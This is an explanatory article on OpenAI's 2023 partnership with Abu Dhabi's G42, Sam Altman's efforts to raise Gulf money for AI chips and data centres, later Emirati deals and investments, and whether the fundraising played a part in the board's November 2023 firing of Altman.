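# OpenAI's 2023 partnership with G42 and Sam Altman's search for Emirati money to build AI chips

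## The October 2023 agreement between OpenAI and G42

On 18 October 2023 OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, agreed to work with G42, an AI and cloud company in Abu Dhabi, on AI products for the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and the surrounding region. The deal drew scrutiny because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was then asking Gulf and Asian investors to fund a chip venture, and because G42's chairman is also the UAE's national security adviser. People still disagree about whether the fundraising helped cause Altman's firing that November, and about whether Emirati money and G42's links to China made such deals dangerous to US security.

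### G42 and Sheikh Tahnoon

G42 began in Abu Dhabi in 2018. Peng Xiao is its group chief executive, and its chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, a brother of the UAE's president. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes G42 as controlled by Sheikh Tahnoon.

G42 has other investors. Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state investment company, became a minority shareholder in November 2020. Godinho (2020), in *Mubadala acquires stake in Abu Dhabi-based AI specialist G42*, reported that Mubadala would transfer two businesses to G42 as part of the deal, the technology firm Injazat and the data centre operator Khazna. The American private equity firm Silver Lake invested later and put its co-chief executive, Egon Durban, on the board. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in April 2024, according to an account of G42's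 rise on the website OODA Loop. Microsoft was already OpenAI's main investor, so it then had money in both parties to the 2023 agreement. Durban, Brad Smith of Microsoft and Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who heads Mubadala, were all on the board when it met at the end of 2025, according to Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs G42 Board of Directors meeting*.

Sheikh Tahnoon built up his posts over about seven years. The late President Sheikh Khalifa appointed him national security adviser in 2016, according to The National's *Profile* (2023). In April 2020 he became chairman of International Holding Company (IHC), a large listed conglomerate, and that December he joined the new council that oversees Abu Dhabi's finances, investments and oil, according to IHC's *Our leadership*. By early 2023 he also chaired the country's biggest bank, the state fund ADQ and the private investment firm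 Royal Group. In March 2023 the council announced that he would chair the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority (ADIA), a sovereign wealth fund worth $790 billion according to Bloomberg's *Abu Dhabi Reshuffles Boards of Sovereign Wealth Funds* (2023). By the end of that month, seven months before OpenAI signed, he was also Deputy Ruler of Abu Dhabi.

Karen Young, a researcher at Columbia University, told Bloomberg at the time that "there is little difference in private or state entities" across Abu Dhabi's investments. She was talking about IHC and ADQ, but the remark also fits G42, whose chairman advised the Emirati president on security and oversaw a large part of the state's savings.

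Accounts of the chip fundraising sometimes blur the limits of Sheikh Tahnoon's control. The 2023 reshuffle gave Mubadala to another brother, Sheikh Mansour, so Mubadala owns shares in Sheikh Tahnoon's company but is not one of his funds. Sheikh Tahnoon lost ADQ in January 2026, when Abu Dhabi rolled the $263 billion fund into a new one under the crown prince, Sheikh Khaled, according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi rolls $263B sovereign wealth fund ADQ into new investment vehicle* (2026). He kept ADIA and MGX, an Abu Dhabi AI investment fund created in 2024. Al Bayan's notice *طحنون بن زايد يترأس الاجتماع الثالث لمجلس إدارة «إم جي إكس»* (2026) and Al-Ittihad's *بحضور منصور بن زايد وخالد بن محمد بن زايد.. طحنون بن زايد* (2026) show him chairing MGX's board in October 2026 and ADIA's in November.

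### Why chips mattered, and who controlled OpenAI

Large AI models run on specialised chips, most of which the American company Nvidia designs, and in 2023 buyers wanted far more of them than the industry could supply. AI companies need the chips both to train models and to run them. In training, engineers run huge amounts of text and other data through thousands of chips for weeks or months, adjusting the model's internal numbers until its predictions improve. Running the finished model to answer users is called inference. Training is a large expense for each new model, while the cost of inference grows with every question users ask, and after ChatGPT's success OpenAI faced both. Nvidia relies on other companies, chiefly Taiwan's TSMC, to make its chips in factories called fabs. An advanced fab costs well over ten billion dollars and takes years to build, so a chip shortage cannot end quickly,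 and anyone hoping to end it needs very wealthy investors.

OpenAI also had an unusual legal structure in 2023. A nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary that sold ChatGPT. The directors had a duty to the nonprofit's mission of ensuring that highly capable AI benefits humanity, and no comparable duty to investors. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars but had no board seat. Altman was one of six directors, and a majority of the board could dismiss him as chief executive. The board did so on 17 November 2023, thirty days after the G42 signing.

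### The terms of 18 October 2023

Cabral, in *ChatGPT maker OpenAI teams up with Abu Dhabi's G42 in Middle East*, reported the same day that Altman and Peng Xiao had signed the partnership on the sidelines of Gitex Global, a technology conference in Dubai. OpenAI wanted to expand in the Middle East. G42 already developed language models. Its unit Inception had launched Jais, an Arabic-English model, with an Abu Dhabi university and the Silicon Valley company Cerebras.

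G42's announcement is short, and about a third of it is quotations from the two chief executives. Its first substantive term is that the partners would concentrate on financial services, energy, healthcare and public services, where G42 said it already had deep expertise. In Abu Dhabi, these sectors largely involve the state, which runs the public services and owns the oil company.

According to the announcement, OpenAI would provide its generative models and help G42 develop products faster. G42 would build the products and make it easier for organisations in the UAE and the region to integrate the models into their existing computer systems. A bank or ministry, for example, would get an AI tool from G42 that ran on an OpenAI model.

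The last term, on computing, is the hardest to interpret. G42 agreed to "prioritize its substantial AI infrastructure capacity" to support OpenAI's local and regional inference on data centres run by Microsoft Azure, the cloud service on which OpenAI then depended for its computing. The models would therefore answer users in the region from Microsoft's facilities, but the announcement does not specify how G42 would help. G42 owned Khazna, and could have contributed buildings and power, chips, or both. The announcement also gives no capacity figure, location or date. The term covers only inference, not training new models in the Gulf.

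Altman called the partnership "a significant commitment", but the press release gives no sum committed by either side, no duration and no customer names. It also mentions neither an Emirati investment in OpenAI nor a chip venture. These omissions are weak evidence about whether such talks were under way, because a press release about selling software was unlikely to reveal private fundraising, especially for a separate company. Still, a claim that G42 invested in OpenAI or agreed to back Altman's chips as part of the October 2023 agreement would need another source.

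### Stargate UAE

G42 and OpenAI's computing plans became much more concrete on 22 May 2025, when the two companies, with Oracle, Nvidia, SoftBank and Cisco, announced Stargate UAE, a computing cluster in Abu Dhabi. According to the official statement, mohamedbinzayed.ae's *Global tech alliance launches 'Stargate UAE'* (2025), G42, which in 2023 had offered to support inference in Microsoft's data centres, would build the cluster. OpenAI and Oracle would operate it, and Nvidia would supply the chip systems. Sheikh Tahnoon attended the launch.

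The Stargate UAE cluster has a planned capacity of 1 gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, and the partners expected the first 200 megawatts to go live in 2026. It is part of a UAE–US campus with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts on ten square miles. OpenAI's project is only the 1-gigawatt cluster, though writers often confuse the two figures. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE*, the company developed the agreement in close coordination with the US government, and the UAE would in turn invest in Stargate data centres in America.

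War has since complicated the larger plan. Iranian missiles and drones damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE in March 2026, and in April Iran's armed forces released a video warning that Stargate UAE was a potential target. In September six people familiar with the matter told Reuters, in a report carried by The Straits Times, that the UAE was revising its design for the 5-gigawatt campus. Four of them expected a network of sites across the country to replace the single campus. Officials were also considering air defences and underground halls. The six sources, who included a US official, a Western diplomat and industry executives, spoke anonymously. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned but said the project's specifics were under continuous review, and OpenAI reported "good progress". These accounts may be compatible, because two of the sources expected the first phase, Stargate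 UAE, to go ahead with some added protection, which would mean that only the rest of the campus might move.

Reuters put the cost of the cluster at $30 billion and reported that the first 200 megawatts were still due in 2026. The research group Epoch AI tracks the site through satellite images and company disclosures. Its *OpenAI Stargate UAE* includes an undated satellite reading that shows two partly constructed buildings, no clear sign of others, and no computing power in operation. On 23 November 2026, about five weeks before the end of the year, Epoch AI still listed the data centre as under construction. The first 200 megawatts could still open on time, since part of a site can operate while builders finish the rest. Epoch AI projected the full 1,000 megawatts for the first quarter of 2028 at a capital cost of $37.9 billion, and judged that G42 probably owns the chips that OpenAI will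 use.

### The agreements of 2 November 2026

On 2 November 2026, with Altman back in Abu Dhabi, the crown prince watched OpenAI and Abu Dhabi organisations sign four agreements. G42 took part through a subsidiary, Inception42. Gulf News' *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* carries the fullest account of the terms, from the state news agency WAM.

| Abu Dhabi parties | What they agreed with OpenAI |
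|---|---|
| ADNOC, the state oil company, and Inception42 | To use OpenAI's models across ADNOC's operations |
| Abu Dhabi Government | To put policies and regulations into machine-readable form, so that AI can help officials with compliance checks |
| Mubadala and Inception42 | To apply AI to investment analysis, finding opportunities and assessing risk |
| Inception42 | To promote AI in government, business and education for five years |

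The ADNOC agreement is the most detailed. Stanciuc (2026), in *ADNOC signs deal with OpenAI and G42 to deploy Frontier AI agents*, describes a multi-year arrangement to combine OpenAI's models with ADNOC's industrial data, on computing infrastructure that G42 provides inside the UAE. The first use will be planning how to develop oil and gas fields. ADNOC has not yet deployed the system, but expects it to produce in hours a complete plan that now takes months, with human experts overseeing the major decisions. The parties did not disclose the deal's value or a rollout date.

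The government project is further along. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Altman signs four Abu Dhabi deals, from permits to Mubadala investments* that a pilot on food imports is already under way with the emirate's agriculture and food safety authority. Officials can trace each AI assessment to the rule behind it, and they make the final decision. The pilot runs on chips in UAE data centres, so OpenAI has inference capacity in the country whether or not any of Stargate UAE is working yet. During the same visit, regional funds were reportedly discussing joining an OpenAI financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion, according to Lee (2026) in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*.

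Much of this resembles the 2023 plan. There are now agreements covering energy, with ADNOC, finance, with Mubadala, and public services, through the permit checks. In two of these three sectors, a G42 company is again adapting OpenAI's models to the needs of local organisations. Of the sectors on the original list, only healthcare has no agreement of its own. The published terms do not show that the 2023 agreement led to these results. Each of the 2026 arrangements was newly signed, and accounts of the signing do not trace any of them to the earlier deal. The Stargate UAE announcements did not link that project to the 2023 agreement either. OpenAI presented it as the first partnership in a new programme, OpenAI for Countries.

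No identifiable product can be credited to the October 2023 agreement on the basis of these announcements. The original text named none, and the generative AI tools that G42's companies showed at Gitex that week already existed when Altman signed. G42 may have built a product on an OpenAI model in the following three years and sold it under its own name. The agreement allowed this and did not require anyone to advertise it. ADNOC's claim to be the first energy company to use OpenAI Frontier does not rule this out, because OpenAI launched Frontier, a platform for building and managing AI agents, only in February 2026. An energy company could have used an older OpenAI model through G42 before then.

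## What Altman proposed to build and whom he asked to pay

While OpenAI and G42 were agreeing to sell AI products in the Gulf, Altman was asking investors to pay for chips. His plan and the sum he sought changed several times over the following year. Most public information about the plan comes from anonymous sources who spoke to Bloomberg, the Financial Times, the Wall Street Journal and the New York Times. Each report describes the plan at one moment, so a figure or an investor in one row of this table may not apply to another row.

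| Report | What Altman wanted to build | Sum | Possible investors named | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg, November 2023 | Tigris, a company to design AI chips | Tens of billions of dollars, which also covered a separate hardware device | SoftBank, Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, Mubadala | Anonymous people familiar with the talks |
| Bloomberg, January 2024 | A global network of fabs | $8 billion to $10 billion in the talks with G42, no overall total | G42, SoftBank | Anonymous people with knowledge of the plans |
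| Financial Times, January 2024 | AI chips and the fabs to make them | Unclear | Sheikh Tahnoon and other Middle Eastern investors | Anonymous people with direct knowledge of the talks |
| Wall Street Journal, February 2024 | Fabs, and more power for AI | $5 trillion to $7 trillion | The UAE government and others | One anonymous person for the figure |
| New York Times, September 2024 | Fabs and data centres | Trillions at first, later hundreds of billions | The UAE, including MGX | Nine anonymous people close to the discussions |

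### Tigris, November 2023

Bloomberg reported within days of Altman's firing that he had been travelling to the Middle East in the weeks before it to raise money for a chip company code-named Tigris. He had not yet formed the company, and the talks were at an early stage. Fortune republished the report as *Sam Altman was fundraising in the Middle East*.

Tigris would have designed Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), a type of chip that Google developed for its own AI work. A TPU handles a narrower range of calculations than Nvidia's processors, which can make it cheaper for a company that runs similar models all day. Altman argued that the new chips would undercut Nvidia's and reduce the cost of running ChatGPT and OpenAI's image generator, Dall-E. Bloomberg's November account does not mention building factories, which a chip designer such as Nvidia does not need.

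Bloomberg's sources gave "tens of billions" as the total Altman was seeking for both the chip venture and a consumer device he was developing with Jony Ive, Apple's former design chief. They did not say how much was for chips.

That autumn, the venture firm Thrive Capital was leading a deal to buy OpenAI shares from employees that valued the company at $86 billion. SoftBank and others wanted to join, but OpenAI put them on a waiting list, and two people told Bloomberg that Altman encouraged investors to look at his new ventures in the meantime. An investor who met Altman in those weeks could therefore have been discussing OpenAI shares, the device, the chip company or some combination of them. Mubadala and SoftBank declined to comment, and the Saudi fund did not immediately respond.

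Mubadala was the only Emirati investor named in that first report. Sheikh Mansour chairs Mubadala, so the report does not connect Sheikh Tahnoon to Tigris. In December, people told Bloomberg that G42 had also held talks with Altman.

### A network of fabs, January 2024

Altman resumed the chip project after he returned to OpenAI. By January he wanted to manufacture chips as well, according to the Bloomberg report *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman is fundraising for a network of AI chips* (Ludlow, Bass and colleagues, 2024). This would have cost far more than Tigris. Amazon, Google and Microsoft design their own chips but leave the manufacturing to others.

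People familiar with Altman's reasoning told Bloomberg that he relied on forecasts that production of AI chips would fall short of demand. Because fabs take so long to build, he believed the industry had to start at once to have enough chips near the end of the decade. He planned to work with established manufacturers. Ludlow and colleagues listed Intel, TSMC and Samsung as potential partners, though mainly because those three lead the market.

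The $8 billion to $10 billion that Altman and G42 had discussed might not have paid for one leading fab. It may have been a first contribution to a larger fund, or a figure from when the plan was still mainly about design. Bloomberg's sources had given the figure in December, and by late January the state of the talks was unclear.

That month, the Financial Times reported that Altman was discussing funding with Sheikh Tahnoon himself and a manufacturing partnership with TSMC, citing people with direct knowledge of the talks. OODA Loop reproduced the report's text. The newspaper did not identify which of the institutions Tahnoon chaired would pay. The difference matters because ADIA invests state savings, while G42 has private shareholders.

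### The figure of $5 trillion to $7 trillion

On 8 February 2024, The Wall Street Journal reported that the project could require raising as much as $5 trillion to $7 trillion, the figure that made the plan famous. Several people told the newspaper that the project would cost several trillion dollars, but only one gave the $5 trillion to $7 trillion range (OODA Loop, 2024).

Under this version, four groups would share the work:

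- Investors, mainly from the Middle East, would supply much of the capital. Chipmakers and power companies would also put up money, according to the Journal passage in HITB's *Sam Altman seeking trillions for AI chip fabrication from UAE, others*.
- Existing chipmakers such as TSMC would build and run the fabs. Maginative's *Sam Altman Is Raising Trillions to Boost the World's Chip-Building Capacity* describes potentially dozens of them over a few years.
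- Power companies would be partners because the extra chips would need far more electricity.
- OpenAI would be a major customer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman aims to build trillion-dollar AI chip infrastructure*.

A company that builds a chip factory spends the money years before it sells a chip, and it can lose heavily if demand drops in the meantime. Under the arrangement, outside investors would take on much of that cost, and a large customer would make the factories less likely to sit idle. TSMC would contribute the expertise that OpenAI and the investors lacked.

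The semiconductor industry sold $526 billion worth of chips worldwide in 2023, according to Semiconductor Industry Association data cited by the Marketing AI Institute. Altman's reported range was roughly ten to thirteen times that amount.

About a week after the Journal's article, Stephanie Palazzolo of The Information reported that Altman had privately explained the figure as the total that all participants would need to invest over several years in chip manufacturing and in land and power for data centres. He was probably not trying to raise the whole sum himself.

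Later reporting supports this reading. The New York Times described Altman's visit to TSMC's headquarters in an article republished by the Oman Observer as *Behind OpenAI's audacious plan to make AI flow like electricity* (2024). Two people briefed on the conversation said Altman told executives it would take $7 trillion and many years to build 36 fabs and additional data centres. The Times put the cost of a fab at up to $43 billion. At that price, 36 fabs would cost about $1.5 trillion, less than a quarter of the total, so most of the money would have had to go to other things.

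The reports from Bloomberg and The New York Times do not establish that Altman was seeking $7 trillion when the board fired him on 17 November 2023. Bloomberg's sources spoke that autumn of tens of billions of dollars for two ventures, and in December of $8 billion to $10 billion from G42. The New York Times traced the start of a "multitrillion-dollar" pitch to late 2023 and placed the TSMC visit shortly after the fundraising began, but gave no exact date for either. Altman may therefore have mentioned trillions in private before the new year, but the article does not link that figure to Tigris or to the weeks before his firing.

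### Whether the plan was serious

Altman defended the idea in public without endorsing the number. He wrote on X that the world needed more fabs, energy and data centres than anyone was planning to build, and that OpenAI would try to help. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made a similar case that month at an event in the UAE. He predicted that the world would need $1 trillion of new data centres within four to five years, although he joked that $7 trillion would buy "all the GPUs, apparently". Nvidia sells the chips that fill data centres, so Huang had an interest in high forecasts. Altman had a reason besides money to go to the UAE. It had electricity to spare, while American companies were struggling to find enough for new data centres.

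Sam Lessin, an investor and early Facebook executive, called the fundraising "showmanship" meant to attract loyal followers. Daniel (2024) collected other objections in *Sam Altman's $7 trillion AI chip dream has him rounding on critics*. Sasha Luccioni of the AI company Hugging Face warned that the project would consume astronomical amounts of water and rare earth minerals. The psychologist Gary Marcus asked why society should commit so much to large language models before knowing whether they would deliver. Altman replied on X that people could "grind to help secure our collective future" or write Substacks about why the effort would fail. He expressed impatience with critics such as Marcus, who had published on Substack, but did not answer their questions.

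Specialists in the chip industry had more practical doubts. Alexis Serfaty of the consultancy Eurasia Group told Nover in *Sam Altman's wish on a $7 trillion star* that the sum was "preposterously high and also seemingly arbitrary". Serfaty calculated that $7 trillion would buy 300 fabs and said that too few people in the world knew how to run them. The calculation assumes that all the money would go to fabs. Altman reportedly told TSMC that he wanted 36, though even that many would have faced a shortage of experts. According to one of the New York Times' sources, TSMC's executives thought so little of the proposal that they began calling Altman a "podcasting bro". They considered even a few extra fabs very risky.

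OpenAI denied the largest version of the proposal in September 2024. "We are not, nor have we ever been considering multitrillion-dollar projects," its spokesperson Liz Bourgeois told the New York Times. She added that AI infrastructure could cost everyone trillions over several decades, and that OpenAI was exploring projects worth hundreds of billions. Her explanation is close to the one The Information had reported in February, but it is harder to reconcile with the account of the TSMC meeting, in which Altman presented the 36 fabs and the $7 trillion as his own vision.

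OpenAI's later spending commitments suggest that Altman was serious about the need for far more computing. By July 2026, the company had committed more than $665 billion to chips and data centres, according to reporting by The Information cited in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). That is about a tenth of $7 trillion, and it doesn't show that financing dozens of new fabs was a sound idea.

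### From fabs to data centres

Emirati interest in the chip venture continued after the plan was ridiculed. In March 2024 the Financial Times reported that MGX, which Abu Dhabi had just set up with G42 and Mubadala as founding partners, was in early talks to support the venture, according to Firstpost's *OpenAI's Sam Altman may sign Abu Dhabi's richest to invest* (2024). The same month, the UAE's AI minister, Omar Al Olama, told the New York Times that there "is a business case" for such a large deal. Neither report describes a signed agreement.

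By September the project had become a broad plan for computing infrastructure. According to the New York Times' nine sources, the original scheme was for the UAE to pay for several fabs, which would lower manufacturing costs for companies like TSMC. TSMC could then make more chips for Nvidia, and OpenAI and others would install them in new data centres, some of them in the UAE. Tigris was supposed to challenge Nvidia, but Nvidia was now one of the plan's main beneficiaries. Altman also held talks with Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea.

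Altman then reduced his target to hundreds of billions of dollars and decided to start with data centres in the United States, partly because of security objections in Washington. OpenAI proposed American sites that would each cost $100 billion, hold 2 million AI chips and draw 5 gigawatts of power. It discussed other sites with officials in Japan and Germany. The New York Times reported that it was still "hazy" who would pay, who would receive the money and what they would build. Stargate UAE, announced the following May, turned the data centre part of the plan into a specific project but did not include a fab.

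In October 2024, Reuters reported that OpenAI had dropped the factory plan "for now" because a network of fabs would cost too much and take too long (republished in Pakistan Today as *OpenAI builds first chip with Broadcom and TSMC, scales back foundry ambition*). OpenAI would instead design a chip with Broadcom, an American semiconductor company, and have TSMC make it. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI had a chip team of about 20 people, including engineers who had worked on Google's TPUs, and hoped to have the chip by 2026. DatacenterDynamics reported that OpenAI had already secured manufacturing capacity at TSMC.

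OpenAI and Broadcom unveiled their Jalapeño chip on 24 June 2026. OpenAI designed it specifically for inference on large language models and, based on early tests, expects it to do substantially more work per unit of electricity than the best existing chips. The Indian news agency ANI reported in *OpenAI, Broadcom Launch Jalapeno AI Chip for LLM Inference* (2026) that data centre partners including Microsoft would begin installing it by the end of 2026.

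Jalapeño, like Tigris, was meant to make OpenAI's models cheaper to run. Tigris would have been a new company with its own investors, whereas Jalapeño is an OpenAI product. OpenAI pays existing companies to help design and make Jalapeño, so the project needed no $43 billion factories or separate Gulf fund.

### Emirati money in OpenAI

Emirati investors put money into OpenAI itself. In September 2024 MGX was in talks to join a $6.5 billion funding round at a valuation of $150 billion, and it invested when the round closed that October. In January 2025 OpenAI named MGX as one of the first four equity investors in Stargate, its American data centre venture.

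By 2026 MGX had stakes in OpenAI and two of its rivals, Anthropic and xAI. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI is in talks with Abu Dhabi's MGX and BlackRock*, relayed a Bloomberg report that MGX was discussing an investment of up to $10 billion in OpenAI by a group of UAE funds. OpenAI was then seeking $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

By 6 November OpenAI had settled for a smaller round of at most $20 billion, in two parts, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. The UAE group had committed billions and would probably be the largest investor, according to 钛媒体's *阿联酋投资者集团将成OpenAI新一轮融资最大投资方*. Sources told Bloomberg that investors, whom they did not name, wired the first $11 billion that day. The Emirati state news agency WAM then reported that SoftBank and MGX had taken part, in a story carried by الإمارات اليوم as *«أوبن.إيه.آي» تنجز صفقة تمويل بـ 11 مليار دولار* (2026). WAM did not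 give MGX's share, so the $10 billion from October is known only as the maximum that investors discussed, not as an amount paid.

Even an exact figure for MGX might overstate the Emirati contribution, because some of the money it invests may come from abroad. MGX raised nearly $50 billion from outside investors in 2026, according to *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders* (Dina, 2026).

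No Emirati money is publicly known to have gone into a chip company or fab of Altman's. The reports about Tigris, the G42 talks and the MGX talks describe negotiations but no completed investment. MGX's investment in OpenAI may have helped pay for the Jalapeño chip indirectly, because OpenAI could spend general funding on chip design, but it would not have given MGX a stake in a separate chip business.

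## Whether the fundraising helped cause Altman's firing

The board fired Altman while he was raising money for Tigris, the chip company he hoped to start. Bloomberg reported almost immediately that some directors disliked the fundraising, and that report is still the main reason to suspect a link. The directors who have since explained the decision, partly under oath, have given other reasons.

### The crisis of 17 to 22 November 2023

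OpenAI's board then had six members. Three worked at the company. They were Altman; Greg Brockman, the company's president and the board's chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The three outside directors were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Sutskever and the outside directors removed Altman and Brockman.

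- On Friday 17 November, Sutskever told Altman on a video call that the board was firing him. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Brockman lost the chairmanship and resigned within hours.
- On Saturday 18 November, Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff that the board had not acted because of any malfeasance.
- On Sunday 19 November, talks on Altman's return collapsed and the board named Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive, as Fortune (2023) reported.
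- Over the next two days, almost all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to quit unless Altman returned. Sutskever signed too. Shear threatened to resign unless the board produced evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*.
- Late on Tuesday 21 November, already 22 November on the US East Coast, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. D'Angelo was the only director from the old board to keep a seat.

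### How the fundraising could have mattered

The directors had good reason to object to a chip company. A venture funded by sovereign wealth funds would have been outside the nonprofit board's control. OpenAI might have become one of its main customers, with Altman on both sides of the deal. He was also seeking tens of billions of dollars for the chip company and a consumer device when investors valued OpenAI at $86 billion. A board could have fired him for this alone, or for this among other reasons.

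But the fundraising may have had little to do with the firing. The chip talks were at an early stage, and the directors had older disputes with Altman about matters closer to their own work. If they fired him because they no longer believed what he told them, they would probably have done so even if he had never sought money in the Gulf.

The fundraising may also have mattered as an example of the conduct that had cost Altman the directors' trust. He was using OpenAI's reputation to raise money for companies the board did not control. If he told the directors little about it, they would have seen the same lack of candour they complained of elsewhere. But Bloomberg, which reported their displeasure, did not say how they had learned of the venture.

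### The reasons given in 2023

The board's only public explanation was that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this hindered its ability to do its job. OpenAI (2023) published the statement on the day of the firing and gave no examples in it, so the charge could refer to the chip venture or to almost anything else Altman discussed with the directors.

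Bloomberg's *OpenAI Altman Ouster Followed Debates Between Altman, Board* (2023) soon gave a more specific account, reporting that Sutskever and his allies "chafed" at Altman's efforts to raise money off OpenAI's name and worried that the new businesses might not share its governance model. Bloomberg attributed this to one anonymous person, apparently the source it had just described as having knowledge of the investment proposal. That person did not necessarily know how the board had reached its decision. A person with direct knowledge of the dispute told Bloomberg about clashes over safety, the speed of development and commercialisation.

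Bloomberg was also cautious about whether the fundraising contributed to the firing. In the shorter version that The Japan Times (2023) printed, it wrote that Altman's ambitions "may have also played a role". Its follow-up on 19 November, which Fortune republished, said his side ventures had complicated an already strained relationship. That leaves open whether the directors would have fired him without those ventures.

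Lightcap told staff in a memo that Altman's firing was not over "malfeasance or anything related to our financial, business, safety, or security/privacy practices". He called it a breakdown in communication between Altman and the board. The memo makes fraud or a security breach at OpenAI an unlikely cause. It is weaker evidence against Tigris as a cause, because Tigris would have been a separate company, not one of OpenAI's own practices. The memo is also limited as evidence because Lightcap was not a director, and OpenAI later said that its senior leaders had unanimously asked for Altman's return.

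Three weeks later, Bloomberg published a fuller account, *OpenAI's Altman Ouster Was Result of Drawn-Out Tensions* (2023), citing multiple people familiar with the board's thinking. They described months of concern about Altman's manoeuvring and lack of transparency, and one said that board members had begun discussing his removal earlier in the autumn. The article does not mention the chip fundraising.

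In the most detailed episode in that account, Altman tried in October to have Toner removed from the board over a research paper she had co-written, which criticised some of OpenAI's safety practices. People told Bloomberg that he misrepresented directors' views to one another in the process. He allegedly told some of them that McCauley had said "Helen's obviously got to go", which McCauley disputed. An OpenAI spokesperson said that Altman remembered the conversations very differently. But during the talks on his return, he offered to apologise publicly for misrepresenting some directors' views. The board was wary because an apology for one incident might suggest that it had fired him for that incident alone.

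Altman was raising money in the weeks before the firing, but in October he was also trying to remove a director, and OpenAI reduced Sutskever's responsibilities the same month. Any of these events could explain why the conflict led to Altman's firing in November, which weakens the argument that the timing points to the fundraising.

### The law firm's review and Toner's account

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale in December 2023 to investigate the firing. The firm conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale found that a breakdown in trust had led to the firing, and that the previous board's statement of 17 November accurately described its reasons. It also found that the previous board had not acted because of worries about how safe or secure OpenAI's products were, how fast the company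 was developing them, the state of its finances, or what it had told investors, customers and partners. WilmerHale concluded that the previous board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

The summary is good evidence for a loss of trust, and it contradicts part of Bloomberg's first report, which described disputes over safety and speed. It does not settle whether the chip venture contributed to that loss. It rules out OpenAI's finances and statements to investors as causes, but Altman's pitch for a company of his own might fall outside both.

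OpenAI did not publish the full report (OODA Loop, 2024), so outsiders cannot check whether the lawyers asked about Tigris. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who had joined the board after the firing, oversaw the review. McCauley later testified that she had doubted Taylor's ability to be impartial about Altman, who had earlier proposed him for the board. Sutskever testified that he had no reason to doubt Taylor's or Summers's independence.

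OpenAI strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy when the review ended. The change may have been a response to Altman raising money for his own chip company, but another conflict the directors had already faced could explain it equally well. In May 2024 Toner said on a podcast that Altman had not told the board he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, a venture fund that invests in young AI companies. She also said that the board had received no warning before OpenAI released ChatGPT, as Fortune (2024) reported.

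*'Sideshow' concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) excerpts a deposition in which Toner explained the problem with the fund more fully. D'Angelo heard questions about the fund at a dinner and emailed the board, and the directors learned from the replies that Altman owned it. OpenAI was lending engineering expertise and time to the fund's companies, though OpenAI's own investors might not benefit. Altman had also not disclosed his stake while serving on the board as a director with supposedly no financial interest in OpenAI.

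The Startup Fund best supports the view that the chip fundraising was part of a wider loss of trust. In both cases Altman had an outside venture that benefited from its association with OpenAI. But Toner described how the board discovered an undisclosed interest in the fund, while no director has publicly described a similar discovery about Tigris.

Two books from 2025 also focus on conflicts inside the company. In an interview summarised in TWiT's *The Optimist's Gambit*, Keach Hagey, the Wall Street Journal reporter who wrote *The Optimist*, described "a year-long power struggle about who should be on the board" and specific occasions when directors felt misled. One of these concerned what Altman had told them about safety approvals, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an extract from the book. Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* opens with the firing and presents it as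 a sign of deep instability within OpenAI, according to a summary on Pedro Doria's wiki.

### The testimony in Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued the company, Altman and Brockman in 2024 for allegedly abandoning its nonprofit mission. The people involved in the firing testified in the case, first in depositions and then at a trial in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026.

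In his October 2025 deposition, Sutskever said he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year before the firing. It had not seemed feasible until a series of departures left a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam". At the outside directors' request, he then wrote them a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He testified that he had wanted the directors to know about this conduct and that he thought termination was appropriate. He therefore wanted to remove Altman well before the autumn trips for Tigris, although the fundraising could still have influenced him or the other directors later.

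In the published extracts of *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, only one passage comes close to discussing outside ventures. Sutskever wrote that Altman had lost an earlier job, running the start-up programme Y Combinator, partly because he was "starting lots of new projects". Sutskever heard this from Murati, who was relaying a conversation with Lightcap, and he did not check it with Lightcap.

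McCauley confirmed six reasons for the firing in her deposition, which Heath also excerpted. Four concerned products:

- Altman had told the board that an internal safety panel had approved three enhancements to GPT-4.
- He had not disclosed that a GPT-4 test had gone ahead in India without the panel's review.
- He had not informed the board before ChatGPT's release.
- He had wrongly claimed that OpenAI's lawyers considered a review of GPT-4 Turbo unnecessary.

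The other two were his delays in adding an AI safety expert to the board and his alleged misquoting of McCauley about Toner. These examples fit WilmerHale's findings better than they may seem to, because the directors could distrust what Altman told them about safety reviews without believing a particular product was dangerous.

None of the six reasons involves chips or investors. However, the list may be incomplete, because the lawyer chose which incidents to ask about and McCauley confirmed that each had been a factor for her.

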